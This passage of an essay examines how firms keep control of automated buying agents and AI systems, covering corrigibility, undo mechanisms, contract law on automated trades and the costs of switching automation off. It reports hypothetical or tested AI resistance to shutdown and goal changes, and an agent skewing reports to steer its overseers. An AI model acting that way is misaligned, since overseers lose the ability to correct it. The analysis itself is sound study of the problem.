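The robot must also be uncertain about the right things. According to *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), the proof that a machine will accept its off switch requires a correctly specified model of what people value, and a machine without one may resist correction. For example, an agent might be unsure how its manager weighs price against delivery time but have no notion that the manager also cares how a supplier treats its workers. If the manager blocked an order for that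 reason, the agent would conclude that it had misjudged the price and propose the same supplier again at a discount.

Finally, real machines may not be uncertain about their goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a setback for any agent with a settled goal, much as a halt is for the steel program. It conjectures that settled goals are the normal case, but acknowledges that this conjecture has serious rivals. Claude Code asks for clarification more often on complex tasks, which at least looks like deference under uncertainty. But engineers do not usually give a language model an explicit probability for each thing its user might want, so the game's guarantee does not directly apply.

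### Accepting a changed instruction

A machine is corrigible if it lets people switch it off or change its instructions without trying to stop or manipulate them. Nate Soares and three colleagues introduced a formal treatment of this property in *Corrigibility* (2015). One method they studied makes a machine indifferent to shutdown by adjusting the score it assigns to that outcome.

The steel program scores 98 if it keeps running and 70 if the manager halts it. Engineers could add 28 points for a halt, which would make the two scores equal and remove the program's reason to avoid being halted. If they add only 20, the program still has a reason to avoid it. If they add 40, a halt scores 110, and the program can gain by provoking one, perhaps by ordering an absurd amount of steel. The correct bonus depends on the difference between the two expected scores, so it changes whenever that difference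 does.

Even the exact bonus gives a program no reason to protect its off switch. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best this approach achieved was a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. If the switch breaks and repairing it would delay a steel order by a minute, an indifferent program leaves it broken.

A changed instruction raises the same problem. In March the manager decides to save cash by holding only a week's supply of steel. The program judges this change by its existing goal and finds it bad, because the presses will run short more often. Both the 2017 and the 2025 papers on the off-switch game note that a machine may resist having its goals changed as well as being switched off.

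Shutdown is simple to test because anyone can check whether the program still places orders. A new instruction is harder to test because it could be almost anything. Engineers have to specify who may give it, which earlier instructions it replaces and what the program should do if it is ambiguous. They also have to keep the program from influencing whether anyone gives a new instruction. For example, if the program writes the weekly report the manager uses to decide whether to change its instructions, it can make low stocks look dangerous.

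*Achilles Heels* suggests triggering corrections with an event the agent cannot manipulate, but notes that frequent interruptions like this can hinder its learning. OpenAI's Control Room does something similar for shutdown by withdrawing a job's permission from outside. Withdrawing permission can stop a program from buying steel, but it cannot make the program interpret "hold less stock" as the manager meant it.

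Strict obedience does not solve this either. Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that a machine that follows orders precisely is undesirable because orders can conflict, language is ambiguous and a literal reading can defeat the purpose. In his example, a self-driving car that literally obeyed a passenger's order, "Please stop the car!", might stop in the middle lane of a highway.

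Yampolskiy goes further and argues that people can never fully control advanced AI. He points out that nobody has proved the problem solvable even in principle. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and counts anything short of complete safety as failure. He accepts that people can fully control a simple program, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe. A buying agent falls between these extremes, and his argument does not show how much control a firm can keep over it.

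### Limited ability as the main protection

Some AI models have resisted shutdown in tests. The danger of such resistance depends partly on whether the model could succeed against people trying to stop it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses misalignment, in which a model's behavior or goals conflict with what its developers intended. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low for its models as of July. Its first supporting claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It lists as a limitation of the assessment that it may have underestimated these capabilities.

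Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed that assessment in October for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to how it had trained the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

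This protection weakens as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November with access to much more of Anthropic's data, again found the catastrophic risk from the July models low. But it found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that a companion report found AI development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. If the estimate is right, a gap in ability that would once have taken two years to close would now take about one.

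## What can be undone after a machine has acted

Even an immediate halt does not undo what a machine has already done. Suppose a clerk at the shelving factory enters an order for extra-deep shelves twice, and the software buys 28 tonnes of extra-wide steel the factory does not need, at $1,000 a tonne. The manager can withdraw the standing instruction at any time, but whether this helps with the steel depends on how far the order has progressed.

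### One order from draft to factory floor

The table follows the order through six stages, using made-up prices and assuming that the factory pays as soon as the mill accepts.

| Stage | What withdrawing the instruction does | Who must agree to undo the order | Loss on the $28,000 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted | Keeps the order from going out | Nobody | None |
| Sent | Nothing, unless the factory also tells the mill before it accepts | Usually nobody | None |
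| Accepted | Prevents later orders only | The mill | $2,800 cancellation fee |
| Paid | Prevents later orders only | The mill, which must send a refund | $2,800, plus the wait for the refund |
| Shipped | Prevents later orders only | The mill, which must take the steel back | $11,500 |
| Used in production | Prevents later orders only | Nobody can undo it | $19,600, plus the cost of pressing |

Cancelling costs nothing in the first two stages, but automation makes them shorter. In US law, a buyer can usually withdraw an offer until the seller accepts it, unless the buyer has promised to keep it open. A sales clerk at the mill might take until the afternoon to confirm an order. If the mill also uses software, it may accept the order within a second, before anyone at either firm has seen it, so a kill switch that cancels open orders has almost none left to cancel.

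Once the mill has accepted the order, the manager needs its consent to cancel. A mill with other customers waiting loses little by letting the factory cancel for a 10 percent fee. It will be less willing if steel prices have fallen since the order, because the next buyer would pay less. The factory's chance of canceling depends partly on the mill's order book, which the manager cannot see.

Once the factory has paid, it also risks losing its refund if the mill goes bankrupt. After the mill has cut and shipped the steel, it might take the steel back for $18,000, with the factory paying $1,500 for the truck. At the last stage, the factory has made the steel into 7,000 shelves, which it can sell as scrap for $300 a tonne or store in the hope that someone else wants extra-deep shelves.

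Ordinary steel would be much less of a problem. The factory uses 20 tonnes of it a day, so the manager could keep the extra 28 tonnes and order that much less next time. The manager needs nobody's consent to do this, but it works only for goods the firm will keep using.

### Rollback and compensation

Programmers distinguish two ways of undoing something. A rollback restores an earlier state, as when a database discards a half-finished change. A compensating action, such as a refund or a return, offsets an effect that nobody can erase. If a mill fully refunds a factory's order, the factory gets its money back, but the mill has still lost a place in its production schedule.

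Databases can roll back a change because they block other users from the data until the change is final. If a program moves a pallet from the warehouse record to the truck record and fails halfway, the database restores the first record, and no other user sees the pallet missing. But a long job can keep other users waiting for hours.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a job into shorter steps, each of which finishes and releases its data. They called a job that allows this a saga. The programmer writes a compensating step for each ordinary one. If a job has four steps and the fourth fails, the database runs

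*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *C*₃, *C*₂, *C*₁,

where *T*₁ is the first step and *C*₁ compensates for it. The system guarantees that either every step succeeds or the compensating steps amend what the job has already done.

Even inside a single database, a saga does not guarantee a return to the earlier state, because other users can act on its results before it finishes. If the first step reserves the last free truck, another department may see that none is left and hire one from outside. Releasing the truck later does not cancel that hire.

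The guarantee also requires the compensating steps to work. A programmer who controls the database can make sure that releasing a truck always succeeds. But if the step is "buy steel", the compensating step is "ask the mill to take the steel back", and the mill can refuse.

### Undo for AI agents

Several research groups have adapted sagas to AI agents. *POLAR* (2026) describes two of these systems. SagaLLM (2025) has a language model write the compensating actions while it plans a job, then runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS, whose agents repair faults in cloud computing systems, records the actions they take. If a repair leaves the system worse on a measure of severity, a separate undo agent reverses those actions.

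STRATUS's developers report that, on two sets of test problems, its success rate in repairing faults was at least 1.5 times that of the best earlier agents. That figure covers the whole system, so it does not isolate the benefit of undo. The agents also worked on computers whose earlier settings they could restore, which is much easier than undoing a purchase from another firm.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a procedure for an agent whose action fails. The program first tries again if the fault looks temporary, such as a busy server. If that doesn't work, it prompts the language model for an alternative. If that also fails, it goes through its log of completed actions and compensates for them, starting with those that depend on others. For example, it would cancel a delivery van before the goods the van was going to carry. It then sends a report to the language model,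 which makes a new plan.

The program looks up a compensating action for each entry in the log. This works only if someone has supplied that action and the other party still accepts it. For example, an agent can cancel a hotel booking for free on Monday, but by Friday the free cancellation period may have ended.

There is little evidence on how well agents undo purchases. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories over long periods, calls rollback "the rarest capability". It distinguishes between correcting an agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. Agents that can do the last are the rarest. Two tests, AppWorld and τ-bench, check whether an agent acted correctly but not whether it could trace and undo a wrong action.

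The survey also points out that an agent must prepare for undo when it acts, by recording what a later reversal will need. For a purchase, that means at least the order number, the seller and the cancellation deadline. Without this record, better undo software will not help later.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that firms sort actions in advance by whether they can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all. An agent would need explicit authorization for any action in the last group. A firm could apply this to its approval thresholds, which usually depend on price. A $28,000 steel order that the firm can cancel free of charge within a month could proceed without approval, while a $900 order for made-to-measure brackets would need a person's approval. *POLAR* similarly criticizes SagaLLM and STRATUS because people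 can check the recovery path only after the agent has acted.

Sorting actions one at a time is not always enough, because several agents may build on one another's work. Suppose a buying agent orders the 28 tonnes of steel and a sales agent promises a customer shelves made from it. Returning the steel would then break that promise, so the two agents have to coordinate. The same proposal lists this as an unsolved problem.

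*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that outside institutions could help undo agents' actions. Banks can already void fraudulent transactions, and US law lets consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges. Similar arrangements could protect people whose agents malfunction or are hijacked. But someone would have to review the requests for reversal, and users who expect to get their money back have less reason to watch their agents. Some effects, such as an injury caused by a robot, could not be undone.

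### Why the contract usually stands

The factory usually cannot escape the steel contract by showing that two computers made it. The main US law on the subject is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, from that state's version, lets the parties' electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, so the mill's one-second acceptance is enough.

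The Act gives people a narrow right to undo their own mistakes. Suppose a customer types 100 instead of 10 on a seller's automated website that offers no chance to catch or correct the error. The customer can cancel the order by promptly reporting the mistake and following reasonable instructions for returning the goods, as long as they haven't used or benefited from them. A seller can prevent such cancellations by adding a page that asks the customer to confirm the quantity.

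That right belongs to individuals who make a mistake while dealing with someone else's machine, so it does not help a firm whose own software errs. A different rule covers errors or changes that occur while a message is in transit. If both sides agreed on a checking procedure, and the factory followed it but the mill skipped a check that would have caught the problem, the factory can avoid the effect of the error or change. Here, the software sent exactly the order it had calculated from the clerk's duplicate entry, so nothing went wrong in transit and the factory would have to rely on its contract or on the general law of mistake.

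UNCITRAL's Model Law would also bind the factory to its order, apart from an optional exception for highly unusual orders that the seller should have recognized as such. The accompanying guide applies this exception to programming errors, outside interference and systems that work as designed but produce a surprising result. If the exception applied, the mill could not enforce the order, but it might already have cut the steel.

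Firms can also agree on their own rules, and the guide preserves trading platforms' rules for reversing mistaken trades. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms for firms that use automated systems. The European Law Institute had not yet approved the May 2026 draft. The best time for the factory to negotiate a right to cancel is before its software places the first order, while the mill still wants the business.

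### Quoine v B2C2

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerns a reversal that Quoine carried out in a day but had no right to make. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell there, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. B2C2, a trading firm, used its own program to trade on the exchange.

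On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its pricing program. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders for ether against bitcoin. Someone had disabled the error message that should have reported this. By April 19, other traders had used up all but a few of the remaining orders.

Two traders on the exchange had borrowed ether from Quoine. Because the market was thin, the exchange's software classified their loans as at risk of not being repaid and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. B2C2's program normally calculated its prices from other orders on the exchange. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, compared with the usual price of about 0.04, so that the program could continue when there were too few orders.

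The two programs made 13 trades at about 250 times the usual price. B2C2 sold about 309 ether, normally worth about 12 bitcoin, for about 3,093 bitcoin. One of the borrowers had only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange's software did not check whether the traders could pay. The next day, Quoine's chief technical officer learned of the trades, canceled them and restored the account balances, and B2C2 sued over the cancellation.

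Quoine's user agreement stated that a filled order was "irreversible". A separate risk statement on its website said it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that the statement was not part of the contract. Quoine therefore had to show that a mistake made the trades invalid. Under Singapore law, a contract can be invalid if one side is mistaken about a basic term, such as the price, and the other side knows it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

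Nobody at B2C2 or among the borrowers knew about the trades when they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. Both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so the court inferred B2C2's intentions from what its programmer, Boonen, knew and wanted. It considered the whole period from when he wrote the program until the trades took place, because a person who discovers a fault and leaves a program running to profit from it should not escape responsibility.

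The majority asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he had meant to exploit this. It found that he had not. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, and he learned of Quoine's fault only after the trades. The majority also held that the borrowers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the trades, and that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2.

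Judge Jonathan Mance disagreed. He thought anyone watching would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. B2C2 itself sent Quoine a message at 6:15 the next morning with the words "Major Quoine database breakdown". In his view, a court should be able to consider whether it is fair to keep the benefit of a mistake once it comes to light.

Mance's approach better matches what most people would think of a price 250 times too high. But the majority's rule lets traders rely on completed trades, which they may already have acted on. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's program had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. By the time of the trial, bitcoin had become much more expensive, and the trial judge declined to make Quoine hand over the coins because this would cause it too much hardship. That left B2C2 to claim damages.

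The court's method is harder to apply to a buying agent built on a language model, because its developers cannot predict what it will do. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes the legal scholar L.H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to such an agent may not show enough intent to create a contract. This would help a user who wants to get out of a bad purchase, but it would also give sellers good reason to avoid dealing with that user's agent. The Model Law instead treats the agent's action as the user's, whatever the user intended.

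### Two deliberate reversals

US exchanges had clearer authority than Quoine to cancel trades after the flash crash of May 6, 2010, because their rules already allowed them to cancel "clearly erroneous" ones. That evening they agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60 percent away from the last price before the plunge.

For a share that had traded at $40, this meant canceling sales at $16 or less. An investor who had sold at one cent got the share back, while one who had sold at $17 lost $23 and had no remedy. Some cancellations could also hurt traders who had done nothing wrong. A trader who bought at $10 and resold at $30 expected to make $20. The exchange canceled the purchase but not the sale, so the trader had to buy another share to deliver. Buying it at $40 meant a loss of $10.

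The exchanges chose the 60 percent figure only after the plunge, so nobody who bought during it could know which purchases would stand. In September 2010, the SEC approved rules that set the thresholds in advance, including 30 percent for disruptions that affect 20 or more stocks.

The users of Ethereum, the network on which people trade ether, had no such rule when they faced a theft in 2016. Thousands of computers keep copies of Ethereum's ledger and run programs called smart contracts, which carry out transactions automatically. One of these, The DAO, was an investment fund that had raised ether worth about $150 million that spring. Its investors were supposed to vote on which projects to fund. Its terms gave the code priority over any description of it in ordinary language.

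Because of a flaw in the code, the fund sent withdrawing investors their ether before reducing their recorded balances. On June 17, an attacker used a program that responded to each payment by requesting another before the fund had updated the balance. This allowed an investor with 100 ether to withdraw the same 100 repeatedly. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund.

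The investors had no switch to stop the withdrawals, but the fund's rules kept the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks. Ethereum's developers first proposed freezing the ether, but dropped the plan after finding that it would leave the network open to attack. They then wrote software that would move the ether to a program from which investors could get their money back, but nobody could force the people who ran Ethereum's computers to install the software.

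Most Ethereum users accepted the change to the ledger, which took effect on July 20. It was closer to compensation than to a rollback, because the theft stayed in the ledger's history and other people's transactions since June remained valid. A minority thought that nobody should alter the ledger and continued with the old one, now called Ethereum Classic. The attacker kept the stolen ether there, so the reversal worked only among people who accepted it.

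The exchanges needed an evening to reverse the result and The DAO's investors needed more than a month, largely because the exchanges already had a rule and the authority to apply it. In neither case could the people who gave the original instructions reverse the result themselves. Both reversals also mainly involved changing computer records. An exchange can cancel a sale of shares because the shares still exist, but changing a record cannot recover the sheet steel used to make 7,000 shelves.

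### The EU's rule on stopping smart contracts

Since September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has required some smart contracts to have the kind of switch that The DAO lacked. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Act's requirements include secure access controls, stored records of transactions and code, and a way to end or interrupt the contract safely.

The rule covers only smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data. For example, a manufacturer might use one to share its machines' readings with a repair company in return for automatic payments. The rule would not normally cover a smart contract that buys steel.

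In November 2025, the European Commission proposed dropping these requirements as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. That package is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the AI Act's oversight duties. Taylor Wessing and an opinion prepared for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee (2026) both describe the proposal as removing the requirements, but Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* says technical standards would replace them.

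MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that two Parliament committees published a joint draft in June. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the national governments' position on October 21. The requirements remain in force until the Parliament and the Council agree on a final text and it takes effect.

If The DAO had contained such a switch, someone could have used it on June 17 to protect the ether still in the fund. To recover the ether that had already been moved out, the investors would still have needed other Ethereum users to accept a changed ledger, just as the factory needs the mill to take back its steel.

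## What it costs a firm to switch automation off

The shelving factory needs the mill's consent to cancel a steel order, but it needs no one's consent to shut off the program that placed the order. Somebody then has to do the program's work, and the cost depends on who is left to do it.

Suppose the factory makes $10,000 in profit a day. If it has planners who still schedule by hand now and then, switching the program off might cost a fifth of that profit for five days, or $10,000. If everyone who knew how to plan has retired, the factory might lose four-fifths of its profit for 30 days while others learn, or $240,000. If a fault in the program then starts wasting $2,000 worth of steel a week and the vendor needs a year to fix it, the waste will come to $104,000. The factory should switch the program off if it has practiced planners, but without them it loses less by leaving the program running,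 even though its manager has the same off switch.

### The dependence argument

Samuel Butler worried in 1863 that people could no longer manage without their machines. The best-known modern version of this argument is in the manifesto that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, pressed newspapers into publishing in 1995. Kaczynski was an American mathematician whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and reprinted it in his Wired article *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000).

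Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people. He expects people to let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, without people deliberately handing over power or machines seizing it. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make intelligently. People then cannot switch the machines off, because they depend on them so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

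Joy calls Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but says he saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". Kaczynski's crimes have no bearing on whether the reasoning is sound, and much of it is. It assumes that the off switch works and that people have every right to press it. It does not assume that machines are hostile, so Arthur Samuel's reply that machines have no will does not answer it.

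The last step is weak because people can depend on a job getting done without depending on the machine that does it now. A city would go hungry without food deliveries, but it can change trucking companies. Switching a machine off would be suicidal only if no person or other machine could take over and there were no time to prepare a replacement.

People can also simplify the decisions. A wholesaler cannot set 30,000 reorder points by hand, but it could sell only 3,000 products, or hold twice the stock and check it once a month. It would earn less but might still survive. A whole country can simplify much less, because it cannot cut its food supply by nine-tenths.

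*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how switching AI off could become steadily more costly for firms. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In their account, AI starts with e-mails and office administration and ends up managing supply chains that no person could manage. By then, firms need still more AI to keep pace. Each step saves time or money, and firms that refuse to take it fall behind their competitors.

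Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense costs. The comparison supports their point about cost, but it doesn't show that people lose control of what they depend on. Countries have depended on their grids for about a century, and people still decide which power stations to build, what electricity costs and which lines to disconnect for repairs. Hendrycks and colleagues also predict that people will lose the skills to take command again. That would make AI different from the grid, but they offer no data to support the prediction.

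### Four firms that lost their systems

Cyberattacks in 2025 forced several large firms to work without automated ordering or production at almost no notice.

Attackers got into the computers of Marks and Spencer (M&S), a British food and clothing retailer, on April 17 by impersonating someone. M&S noticed two days later. Its executives told members of Parliament, in the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), that the company had chosen to take systems down as a defense, and that more than half of its systems were unaffected even at the height of the attack. According to M&S's *Half Year Results For The 26 Weeks Ended 27 September 2025* (2025), disconnecting the warehouse systems stopped online clothing and home orders from late April to early June, and customers could not order online for collection in stores until August. The stores stayed open, with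 staff forecasting, ordering and replenishing stock by hand.

Food sales rose 7.8 percent in that half-year, but the profit margin on food fell from 5.1 to 2.0 percent. M&S attributes the fall largely to allocating stock to stores by hand, which led to more food being wasted or sold at a discount. On food sales of about £4.5 billion, the fall in margin comes to about £140 million, though new taxes and levies account for some of it.

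The website had no paper version, and online sales of clothing and home goods fell 42.9 percent, compared with 3.4 percent in stores. The chairman, Archie Norman, told the sub-committee that each week offline cost roughly £10 million in profit. M&S's adjusted profit for the full year fell from £881.1 million to £671.4 million, according to its *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026). The £671.4 million includes £100 million of insurance money and leaves out £131.3 million of costs from the incident.

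United Natural Foods, the main supplier to the American grocery chain Whole Foods, discovered a cyberattack on June 5 and shut down its whole network. CyberScoop's *United Natural Foods loses up to $400M in sales after cyberattack* (2025) reports that electronic ordering came back on June 16 and the other core systems by June 26. In the meantime the company processed orders manually, and The Record's *United Natural Foods says week-long cyber incident will impact quarterly income* (2025) cites local reports that grocery stores tracked deliveries with pen and paper. Some food spoiled and some shelves were empty.

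UNFI's *United Natural Foods, Inc. Provides Business Update* (2025) estimates that the company lost $350 million to $400 million in sales after the cyberattack, and $50 million to $60 million in net income before insurance. UNFI normally sells about $1.8 billion of goods in three weeks, so it lost roughly a fifth of that. Manual work kept much of the trade going but added about $20 million in costs from labor, spoilage and inefficiency, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025).

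The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) could not fall back on paper in the same way. The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* (2025) reports that JLR made no cars at its British factories for five weeks from September 1. A car plant has to bring thousands of parts to the right station in the right order, and clerks using paper cannot keep up with a moving line. Paying suppliers also depended on the computers. JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), issued on September 25, shows that the company was only then starting to clear the backlog of payments.

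The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit, estimated that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) cost the UK about £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 other organizations, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. JLR bore over half of this cost, and the rest, perhaps £900 million, fell on suppliers, dealers and others who had no say in whether JLR's factories ran. JLR's profit before tax and exceptional items for the year was only £14 million, but JLR (2026) also blames lower sales volumes on US tariffs, a difficult Chinese market and the planned end of its older Jaguar models.

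The Japanese drinks company Asahi lost its domestic ordering and shipping systems to a cyberattack on September 29. Its six Japanese breweries were making beer again within days, but staff had to take orders by phone and fax, and the company shipped a reduced range, starting with its best-selling beer. Electronic ordering returned only in early December. In October, beer sales were about 10 percent lower than a year earlier, and soft drink sales were about 40 percent lower.

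Paper worked best for tasks that people could divide among themselves and do approximately, such as sending milk to stores or taking phone orders for one popular beer. It did not work where many records have to match within seconds, as on a website or an assembly line. A firm should therefore judge separately for each task whether it could do without its software.

### How a planned shutdown would differ

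The losses at M&S and UNFI were probably larger than a planned shutdown would cause in its first weeks. An attack may take down payments, invoicing and staff records along with the ordering, and the firm has to rebuild systems it no longer trusts. A manager who plans a shutdown can choose a quiet month, print the reorder points, build up extra stock, warn the suppliers and leave everything else running.

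In other ways the attacks make manual work look better than it is. Everyone at M&S knew the systems would come back. Norman described shop staff working extra hours and technicians getting perhaps three hours of sleep a night, which people will do for a few weeks but not for years. Insurers also wouldn't pay £100 million to a firm that chose to return to manual work. If the food business had stayed at a 2.0 percent margin for good, it would have suffered a heavy loss of income, earning less than half as much as before, but it would have remained profitable.

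A firm's ability to switch automation off depends on its finances as well as its software. A poorer company might not have survived even a few months. Norman told the sub-committee that M&S would have been "kippered", meaning ruined, if the attack had come when he joined, because it then made less than half its present profit and had £2 billion of debt. JLR needed a loan that the British government mostly guaranteed.

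The attacks are also more direct evidence against the dependence argument. M&S and UNFI shut down their own systems, and JLR says it initiated its production stoppage. All three depended heavily on their systems but shut them down because leaving them on looked worse. However, they expected to switch them on again, which makes the decision much easier. M&S has since bought a fully automated clothing warehouse.

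M&S's general counsel, Nick Folland, advised other companies to make sure they can run their business on "pen and paper". Norman contrasted this with banks, which pay for several layers of backup and may hold three times the computing capacity they need, and said a retailer cannot afford that. Most firms that switch automation off must therefore rely on what their staff can still do without it.

### Plants that cannot simply stop

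Some plants, such as aluminum smelters, cannot stop on command. A smelter makes aluminum in cells by passing an electric current through alumina, a compound of aluminum and oxygen, dissolved in molten salt at about 960 degrees Celsius. The current splits the alumina and keeps the salt hot. A smelter wires hundreds of cells in series, so a power failure stops them all at once. Their contents begin to cool, and after roughly four or five hours they start to solidify.

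Workers then have to break the solid material out of the cells and often rebuild the lining, which can take months. In December 2016, a power failure of about five hours froze one of the two lines of cells at the Portland smelter in Australia. The state and federal governments later put up more than A$200 million to help keep the plant open.

Operators can shut down a smelter safely if they have time to drain the metal from the cells before they cut the current. This takes days, so an emergency button cannot replace the procedure. Even then, restarting is slow and expensive. Glass furnaces pose a similar problem, so a bottle factory may stop making bottles but keep the glass hot.

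Smelters had the same problem when people ran them by hand, so automation didn't create it, but it does affect where a firm should put its kill switch. The program that buys alumina can stop for a day without harm because the smelter keeps some in stock. The programs that feed the cells and adjust the current can stop only if someone takes over at once. The plant can therefore do without the software only if its staff know how to run the cells while the cells are hot.

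### Starbucks goes back to counting by hand

In May 2026 Starbucks dropped an AI app from its coffee shops after about nine months and returned to its earlier method. The app, from NomadGo, counted supplies such as milk and syrup so that Starbucks could tell what each shop needed. Rogelberg (2026), in *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*, reports that it often miscounted or mislabeled items and sometimes missed bottles on the shelf. When it overcounted, the shop received too little. Carl Addison, a shift supervisor in Washington State, said the app "got less accurate over time".

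Going back to manual counting was easy because employees had counted the milk themselves until the previous fall and still knew how. A person can also learn to count bottles in minutes. Starbucks had automated the count without rebuilding its whole supply chain around it. Addison said shops had to rearrange their storerooms for the app, which was probably the largest change anyone would want to undo. Starbucks also kept its other AI tools, including one that decides the order in which baristas make drinks.

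The decision was also easier because the app had failed, and a firm gives up nothing by dropping a tool that works worse than its staff. Kaczynski's argument concerns machines that decide better than people, so the Starbucks case cannot test it. A closer test would be a retailer that stopped using accurate forecasting software because of some other danger and had to accept more waste every week afterward.

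M&S was closer to that position, and its system was also recent. It had finished introducing its food forecasting, ordering and allocation software only in the financial year before the attack, so many of the staff who took over the work by hand had probably done it without the software before. A retailer that loses such software after using it for 20 years will have few staff with that experience.

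### How quickly skills fade

Evidence from other jobs suggests that automation erodes some skills more than others. In 2014, the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' skill at handling the aircraft was mostly intact, even though they seldom practiced. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are usually automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing a failed instrument. Purchasing staff would probably also remember how to fill in an order form long after they had lost their sense of how much to order.

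People's skills may fade within months of starting to use automation. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

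The closest case to a firm switching off its software comes from accounting. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied a company that stopped using a program for fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of things like buildings and machines. Employees had lost much of the knowledge they needed to do this work themselves, and hardly anyone had noticed while the program ran. The employees recovered, but they had to relearn the job while doing it.

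M&S's experience is more encouraging. Norman said shop staff worked in ways they "had not done in 30 years", yet the stores stayed open. Much of this work was routine, and people can pick it up again quickly. The costlier failure was misjudging how much food each store would sell.

Firms can preserve such judgment by using it. A chain of 200 stores could have ten of them order by hand each month, so each store took a turn every 20 months. If manual ordering cost a store 3.1 percent of sales, as much as M&S's food margin fell, it would cost the whole chain 0.155 percent, or $155,000 a year on sales of $100 million. The real cost should be lower, because the stores would be prepared. Staff would also learn more than they would from a meeting-room exercise. M&S had run simulations the year before the attack, and Norman said they were nothing like the real thing.

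### Dependence and permanent loss of control

A firm that cannot practically switch off its software today has not necessarily lost control of it permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes permanent loss of control from difficulty intervening. An organization may keep its legal authority and physical access to a system but still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The paper treats loss of control as permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Even a long failure to recover does not prove permanent loss, since recovery may only be slow.

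The shelving factory might fail within three months if it switched its program off today, and training two planners might take a year. But it can keep the program running while it pays two trainees $70,000 each, then switch it off next year. The factory depends on the program now, but it can end that dependence for $140,000. Kaczynski leaves out this possibility when he compares switching off to suicide, because he treats switching off as something done all at once.

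UNFI and M&S recovered from the 2025 attacks by switching their systems back on. According to The Shelby Report (2026), UNFI earned $35 million in a quarter, a year after losing $87 million in the quarter of the attack. These recoveries show that the two firms could survive an interruption, but not that firms can do without the software.

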